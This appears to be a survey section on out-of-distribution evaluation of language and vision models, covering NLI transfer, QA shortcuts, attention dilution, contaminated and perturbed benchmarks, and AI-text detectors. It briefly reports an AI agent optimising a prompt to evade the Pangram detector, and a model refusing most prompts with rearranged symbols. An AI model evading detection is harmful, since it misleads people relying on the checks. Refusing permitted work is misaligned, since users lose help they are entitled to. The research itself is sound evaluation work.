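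Many papers test a language model on a single OOD dataset and treat the score as a measure of its general robustness. That makes sense only if a model that does well on one unfamiliar domain also tends to do well on others.

### Whether one OOD score predicts another

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A woman is playing the violin" implies "A woman is making music" but not "A woman is giving a concert". They used eight public datasets with different kinds of sentences. One of them, PAWS, pairs sentences that share nearly all their words, so a model that relies on shared words may wrongly predict that "The dog chased the cat" implies "The cat chased the dog".

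They fine-tuned seven models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on at most 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI, and tested each model on the other seven datasets. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs for the largest model in each family after fine-tuning on SNLI. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters (%) | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters (%) |
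|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT is 16 points ahead of OLMo2 on SciTail but 20 points behind on PAWS, so if a researcher tested on only one of these datasets, the choice would determine which model came out ahead.

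To separate general skill from robustness, Boglioni and colleagues followed each model through fine-tuning. Scores on two OOD sets often rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. They therefore predicted each OOD score from ID accuracy and correlated what was left over. Let s_t be the ID accuracy at checkpoint t, s_t^d the accuracy on OOD set d, and f^d the curve that best predicts the second from the first. Then

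e_t^d = s_t^d − f^d(s_t)

partial correlation of sets 1 and 2 = corr(e¹, e²).

The residual e resembles effective robustness, except that the baseline comes from checkpoints of the same model instead of from other models. If f^d is a straight line, the partial correlation follows from the three ordinary correlations:

(r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)),

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the two OOD sets, and r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with ID accuracy. Suppose that two OOD sets correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.9 with ID accuracy. The partial correlation is (0.80 − 0.81)/0.19, or about −0.05, so the apparently strong link between the two sets comes entirely from ID accuracy. If each set correlated with ID accuracy at only 0.5, a partial correlation of 0.73 would remain.

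Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the real data. Two OOD sets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not become stronger in larger models, and fine-tuning on MNLI instead of SNLI made little difference.

Some of this inconsistency may be noise. After fine-tuning on SNLI, OPT models of every size scored between 48.6% and 50.6% on PAWS, so they had hardly any success there to correlate with success on other test sets. Neighbouring checkpoints are also nearly identical, so there are fewer independent observations than checkpoints, which makes large correlations of either sign more likely by chance. The study covers only one task, and its authors could not establish whether the models had seen the test sets in pretraining. Even so, the reversal between SciTail and PAWS is far larger than the variation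 between runs, which is enough to justify using several test sets.

### Whether OOD questions expose shortcuts

Researchers also use OOD tests to find out whether a model relies on spurious correlations, often called shortcuts in work on language. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked whether such tests work for models that answer a question by marking a phrase in a passage. If a question begins with "when" and the passage contains only one date, a model can mark the date without understanding the question or the passage.

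One study tested five popular models trained on the SQuAD dataset and several of its own. For each of five known shortcuts, it split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut solves and those it doesn't. A model's reliance on the shortcut is its relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. A model that gets 90% of the first group right and 72% of the second has a reliance of 20%.

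They then ranked the models by average reliance and used Kendall's τ to compare this ranking with the ranking from each test set. The last column of the table gives the average reliance of a model trained on that row's dataset.

| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Reliance after training on it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1 |
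| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2 |

Two of the five out-of-distribution test sets were much worse guides to shortcut reliance than the ordinary in-distribution test. Even a good correlation across all the models didn't guarantee that the top-scoring model relied little on shortcuts. The model with the best score on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could rely on shortcuts 23% more than the least reliant model.

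One reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. A model trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as one trained on SQuAD. If a shortcut also works on the OOD set, relying on it can raise the OOD score. *Think Twice* (2023) had already found that methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts can improve OOD scores without doing so. But shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA contains many of them and still gave the best ranking. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that SearchQA and NaturalQuestions mainly test whether a model can handle their unusual formatting.

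The high correlations may also reflect general skill, because better models may both rely less on shortcuts and score higher on every test. Unlike Boglioni and colleagues, Štefánik and colleagues did not regress out in-distribution accuracy, so it is unclear how much can be learned about shortcuts from TriviaQA scores beyond what can be learned from SQuAD scores.

### Longer inputs and diluted attention

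Length is the one text shift that affects the attention formula directly. Because the softmax weights add up to one, every token in a longer text competes with more others. Suppose that one key's score exceeds all the others by g, and the others are equal. With n keys, its weight is

e^g / (e^g + n − 1).

For g = 5, the right token's weight is 148/(148 + 99), or about 0.60, among 100 keys and about 0.015 among 10,000. That is still the highest weight, but 98.5% of the average comes from the rest of the text. A vision transformer with a fixed image size always has the same number of tokens, so this shift doesn't occur.

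Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that such dilution is unavoidable in a standard transformer once the input is long enough:

1. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so the vectors that enter its first layer come from a finite set.
2. Each feedforward layer is a continuous function, and each attention layer takes weighted averages. Neither can turn bounded vectors into unbounded ones.
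3. The attention scores therefore stay between two limits that do not depend on the length of the text. Let δ be the distance between the limits.
4. No token's weight can then exceed e^δ/n, which goes to zero as n grows.

How soon this matters depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues gave Gemma 2B, a small language model from 2024, a file of about 4,000 tokens. The difference between the highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 across the model's attention heads (the parallel attention operations in each layer). A head with that spread can give at most 7% of its weight to any one of 4,000 tokens. The widest spread was 14.8, which would let a head give up to 73% of its weight to one token among a million. The theorem therefore rules out precise lookups at unlimited length, but not at the lengths people use.

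Veličković and colleagues also trained a model with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set and report one of its features. The training sets had at most 16 items. They then tested it on larger sets, with item values drawn from the same distribution.

| Items in the set | Ordinary softmax (%) | Adaptive temperature (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| 128 | 89.7 | 89.9 |
| 1,024 | 53.8 | 57.7 |
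| 16,384 | 12.4 | 14.0 |

Adaptive temperature, a partial remedy, divides all the scores by a number θ below 1 when the weights are too evenly spread. With θ = 0.5, the top key's lead of 5 over the others becomes 10, and its weight among 10,000 keys rises from 0.015 to 0.69. The gains in the table are small, probably because dilution is not the only problem. In a large set, several items are close to the maximum, and the head sometimes gives the highest score to the wrong one, in which case sharper weights make the mistake worse.

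Trained models offset dilution mainly by learning larger query and key weights, which widen the gaps between scores. For a key to keep an attention weight of 0.60 when the number of keys rises from 100 to 10,000, its lead over the other scores has to grow from 5 to 9.6. Training without long texts does little to push a model towards such a lead. Layer normalisation, which many transformers apply to the vectors before attention, also limits how large the scores can become.

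Designers can help by changing the attention formula. Some multiply the scores by the logarithm of the text's length, so that the gaps between scores grow with the text. Others restrict some heads to nearby tokens, so that fewer tokens share the weight, or remove irrelevant tokens before weights are assigned. Veličković and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B with adaptive temperature on 30 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, and it beat the ordinary version on nearly all of them. It did worse on a few tasks with very long inputs, including two sorting methods, perhaps because the researchers had fitted the rule for setting the temperature on shorter inputs.

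### When the training data are secret

In the experiments on natural language inference and question answering, researchers could measure in-distribution (ID) accuracy on the fine-tuning dataset. Outsiders have no such dataset for a general-purpose language model with undisclosed training data, so they cannot define its ID accuracy or effective robustness.

Well-known tests are a poor way to measure robustness to shift because the models may have trained on them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined six leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. It tested whether the models could fill in hidden parts of sampled questions, and on that basis flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions as memorised. Some of these may have been good guesses, since a model can often work out a plausible answer option. But rewording the questions also lowered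 accuracy, by an average of 20 points in law and ethics.

Researchers have tried three other substitutes: newly written questions, altered versions of old questions, and questions published after a model's training. All three compare a model's performance on familiar and new questions from the same domain, such as arithmetic, so they don't measure robustness to a new domain.

#### Newly written questions

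GSM1k, from 2024, contains 1,000 new arithmetic problems written to match GSM8K, a popular set of school problems. The two sets match on the share of people who solve the problems, the number of steps and the size of the answers. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading ones dropped little or not at all. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the larger drops appeared in certain versions of Phi and Mistral, two families of language models.

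The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems, which suggests that memorisation contributed, but the squared rank correlation was only 0.36. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the new problems may also be harder in a way their creators did not control for, or that models may have become used to GSM8K's style without memorising its answers. Difficulty was also a problem with ImageNet-V2, where most of the drop came from the selection of harder pictures.

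#### Altered templates

GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024, avoids some of these differences by reusing the old problems. It consists of 100 templates made from GSM8K problems, with names, numbers and other details turned into variables (*LPDS*, 2026). A model that has memorised the answer to a problem about Sophie's 31 blocks should fail when Sophie becomes Omar and 31 becomes 46. The original study reported lower accuracy for all 25 models it tested and concluded that they lack genuine reasoning. In a harder version, adding a single clause cut accuracy by up to 65%.

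That conclusion has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 open models with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty, and found a significant change in accuracy in only eight. The correction matters because variants of one template are not independent questions. Suppose a benchmark has 100 templates with 50 variants each, and a model solves either all or none of each template's variants. The standard error of an 80% score is then 4 points, not the 0.6 points calculated by treating all 5,000 variants as independent.

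Długosz and colleagues also found that the altered problems contain larger numbers than the originals. At some cut-off, the share of numbers below it differs by 12 percentage points between the two sets. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from harder arithmetic. Of the eight affected models, some had trouble with the arithmetic, and others lost track of which number belonged to which quantity.

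Newer models handle such changes much better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) added irrelevant context to the same 100 problems. Performance collapsed for GPT-4o mini (2024) but not for o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash (both 2025). *GSM-SEM* (2026) found larger drops when it changed the meaning of the problems as well as the names and numbers, although changing the meaning can also make a problem harder.

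For 2026 models, the results depend on the type of alteration. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, in 13 ways that leave the mathematics unchanged. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about 50% for two smaller open models. It also fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because the model refused most prompts that involved rearranged symbols, which is a failure for the user but not evidence of poor reasoning.

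The small drops also have more than one possible explanation. The problems date from 2024 and 2025, so GPT-5.4 may have trained on them. If it did, it could recognise a disguised problem and recall the answer.

Other alterations still reduce accuracy. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were both about 99% accurate at predicting what short programs do. On altered versions, GPT-5.2 lost about a fifth of its accuracy and Gemini 3 Pro lost none, a large difference that the familiar test did not detect. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added typing errors to questions. GPT-5.4 had the highest accuracy on clean text, 90.8%, but was not correspondingly more robust. The errors lowered its accuracy by 14.7 points when extended reasoning was on.

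#### Questions dated after training

A question published after a model was trained cannot have been in its training data, unless it reuses an older one. Competitions supply such questions every year. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) compared a model's results on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 with those on the 30 problems from 2025, which were released after the model's training data ended.

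| | 1983–2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (%) | 58.5 | 36.7 |
| Problems on which the model finished its reasoning (%) | 62.0 | 36.7 |
| Accuracy when it finished (%) | 90.3 | 100 |
| Accuracy when it didn't finish (%) | 6.6 | 0 |

The 22-point drop came mostly from the model finishing fewer of the 2025 problems, since it was right every time it finished one. The paper attributes the lower completion rate to harder or less familiar problems, and only the 6.6% to remembered answers, which contributed 0.066 × 38%, or 2.5 points, to overall accuracy on the older problems.

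Both inferences are uncertain. A model that has seen a solution may also finish sooner, so memorisation could have raised the 62.0% too. The model left only 19 of the 2025 problems unfinished. If its chance of answering each one correctly were still 6.6%, it would get all 19 wrong about 27% of the time.

Whether a question counts as new also depends on when the model was released. *Seirênes* (2026) treats AIME 2025 as a post-release test for a Qwen2.5 model but not for a Qwen3 model released later that year. It also tests both models on two competitions from February 2026, after both were released. On one of these, its training method raised the Qwen2.5 model's score from 5.3 to 17.8, and memorised answers are unlikely to explain that gain.

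Of the three substitutes, this one works best for current models, but it needs constant renewal. MathArena, a public leaderboard described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), adds recent competitions and research problems as they appear. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 ranked first, and the best open model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, was 20% behind. The gap between closed and open models was wider on tasks that require more than a final answer, including the 2026 US mathematical olympiad. The leaderboard doesn't measure robustness, though, because it has no set of familiar problems matched for difficulty.

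### Unfamiliar objects and hard ones

Vision-language models raise the same difficulty, since many of them also have undisclosed training data. *OODBench* labels individual objects, rather than whole images, as out-of-distribution (OOD). An object is OOD if it is unimportant to the scene, such as a cup in the background of a street photograph, or if it has an unusual form.

To find such objects, the benchmark uses CLIP and BLIP-2, another image-text model, to score how well labelled everyday and driving photographs match the names of the objects in them. An object is flagged if its score is below 0.05 or if another class scores higher. After some checking by hand, ten models were asked whether each picture contained the object, a task on which guessing gets 50%.

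| Model | Ordinary objects (%) | Flagged by one scoring model (%) | Flagged by both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11B | 92.7 | 68.7 | 66.3 |
| InternVL2.5, 8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 8B | 84.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on objects flagged by both scoring models to 73.5%, but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary objects to 78.1%. These models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better.

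The accuracy gap between ordinary and flagged objects looked smaller on harder questions. When asked whether an object was present, GPT-4o scored 94.8% on ordinary objects and 76.4% on those flagged by both models, a drop of 18 points. When it also had to count two kinds of object and compare the numbers, its accuracy fell from 30.8% to 24.4%, a drop of 6 points. Relative to the starting accuracy, the drops are about the same, at 19% and 21%.

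The flagged objects could simply be hard to see. To rule this out, the creators built a comparison set of hard examples by running an object detector on COCO, one of their photograph collections, and choosing the objects it detected with the lowest confidence. The table shows how far accuracy dropped from its level on ordinary COCO objects for five of the nine models they compared.

| Model | Drop on objects flagged by both (points) | Drop on hard examples (points) |
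|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 27.7 | 7.7 |
| Gemini | 25.1 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 17.6 | 31.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 15.5 | 33.2 |
| Average of all nine | 18.8 | 19.2 |

The average drops on flagged objects and hard examples are almost equal, but models with a larger drop on one tended to have a smaller drop on the other. The correlation across the nine models was −0.65, and the drops on hard examples varied much more. Only 206 of the 5,079 flagged objects, or 4%, were also in the hard set (the paper prints this share as 0.04%). The paper concludes that the flagged objects are unfamiliar rather than hard.

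The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that the flagged objects are not hard in the way that confuses this detector. An object can be easy for a detector, which examines each part of a picture, and still be hard for a model that mainly registers the whole scene. Taken literally, the rule that flags an object whenever another class scores higher would flag all but one object in any picture, even an ordinary one.

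The benchmark's check on the training data of open models also doesn't establish that a model faces a new domain. It counts an object as seen only if some training text for that picture mentions it. A model may therefore have trained on the picture itself, with a caption that left out a cup in the background. Such omissions may well explain why the model overlooks background cups, but most people would call this a gap in the captions rather than a new domain.

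Selection by model error is also a concern here, as with ImageNet-A, because LLaVA-NeXT and some of the other tested models use CLIP as their image encoder. Replacing CLIP and BLIP-2 with two other scoring models changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points in the four models tested, so the results do not depend much on that choice. But all four scoring models learned by matching pictures with text, and they may miss the same things. A more direct test would compare flagged and unflagged objects of the same size and visibility.

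### Detecting text from new generators

Detectors of AI-written text face a distribution shift whenever a company releases a new language model. They can be more than 99% accurate on text like their training data. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) tests what happens when either the AI text or the human text changes.

In one study, researchers had language models rewrite the abstracts of scientific papers, then trained a small transformer to distinguish the original sentences from the rewritten ones. When the training and test sentences came from the same generator, the detector caught at least 89% of the AI text in nearly every case. But a detector trained on text from Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of the text from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

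A commercial detector had the same problem. When GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, Pangram flagged only 34% of the model's abstracts as wholly or partly written by AI, although it had been nearly perfect on older models. A new version of Pangram in May did much better. Pangram's developer had reported that the detector caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text. Ren and colleagues suggest that their prompt, their subject matter or the length of the texts may explain the difference, in which case the detector's accuracy depends on several shifts at once.

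People can also create the shift on purpose. Ren and colleagues had an AI agent repeatedly revise a prompt for rewriting text to evade Pangram, an AI-text detector, and Pangram's detection rate fell from 96% to 27%.

Changes in human writing can also cause detectors to misclassify human text as AI-generated. One study measured this on text that was certainly human by training detectors on abstracts from 2010 and testing them on abstracts up to 2020. The share of human sentences that its own detector correctly accepted fell from 85.9% to 73.4%. Another method, which many studies use to estimate how much text in a collection is AI-written, put the share at 2.3% for 2010 and 15.1% for 2020, when it should have been close to zero in both years. Researchers who use models trained on old human text may therefore mistake ordinary changes in style for growing use of AI.

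Retraining solves the problem of new generators after a delay, because anyone can produce labelled text with a new model. Recent human text is harder to obtain, since almost anything written after 2022 might be partly AI-written. Ren and colleagues therefore let the detector adapt to unlabelled texts as they arrive. In its simplest form, the method looks for a classifier that

- labels all the known human texts as human, and
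- labels as few of the new texts as possible as human.

New human texts resemble the known ones, so the classifier still accepts them. Texts from a new generator share features that the known human texts lack, and the classifier can use these to reject them. Its detection rates on unseen generators came close to those of a detector trained on the right generator, and sometimes exceeded them. A second version, meant to handle changes in human writing, used known AI text as the fixed class instead. The share of human sentences it accepted stayed almost constant, at 90.2% in 2010 and 89.8% in 2020, but it was worse at catching AI text.

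This method is domain adaptation rather than domain generalisation, because it needs a batch of texts with enough examples from the new generator. A teacher couldn't use it to check a single essay. It also can't work if AI text becomes indistinguishable from human text. When the two kinds of text are equally common, no detector can be more accurate than (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between their distributions, the same measure that *NICO++* uses for covariate shift. At a TV of 0.4, the best possible detector would be right 70% of the time.
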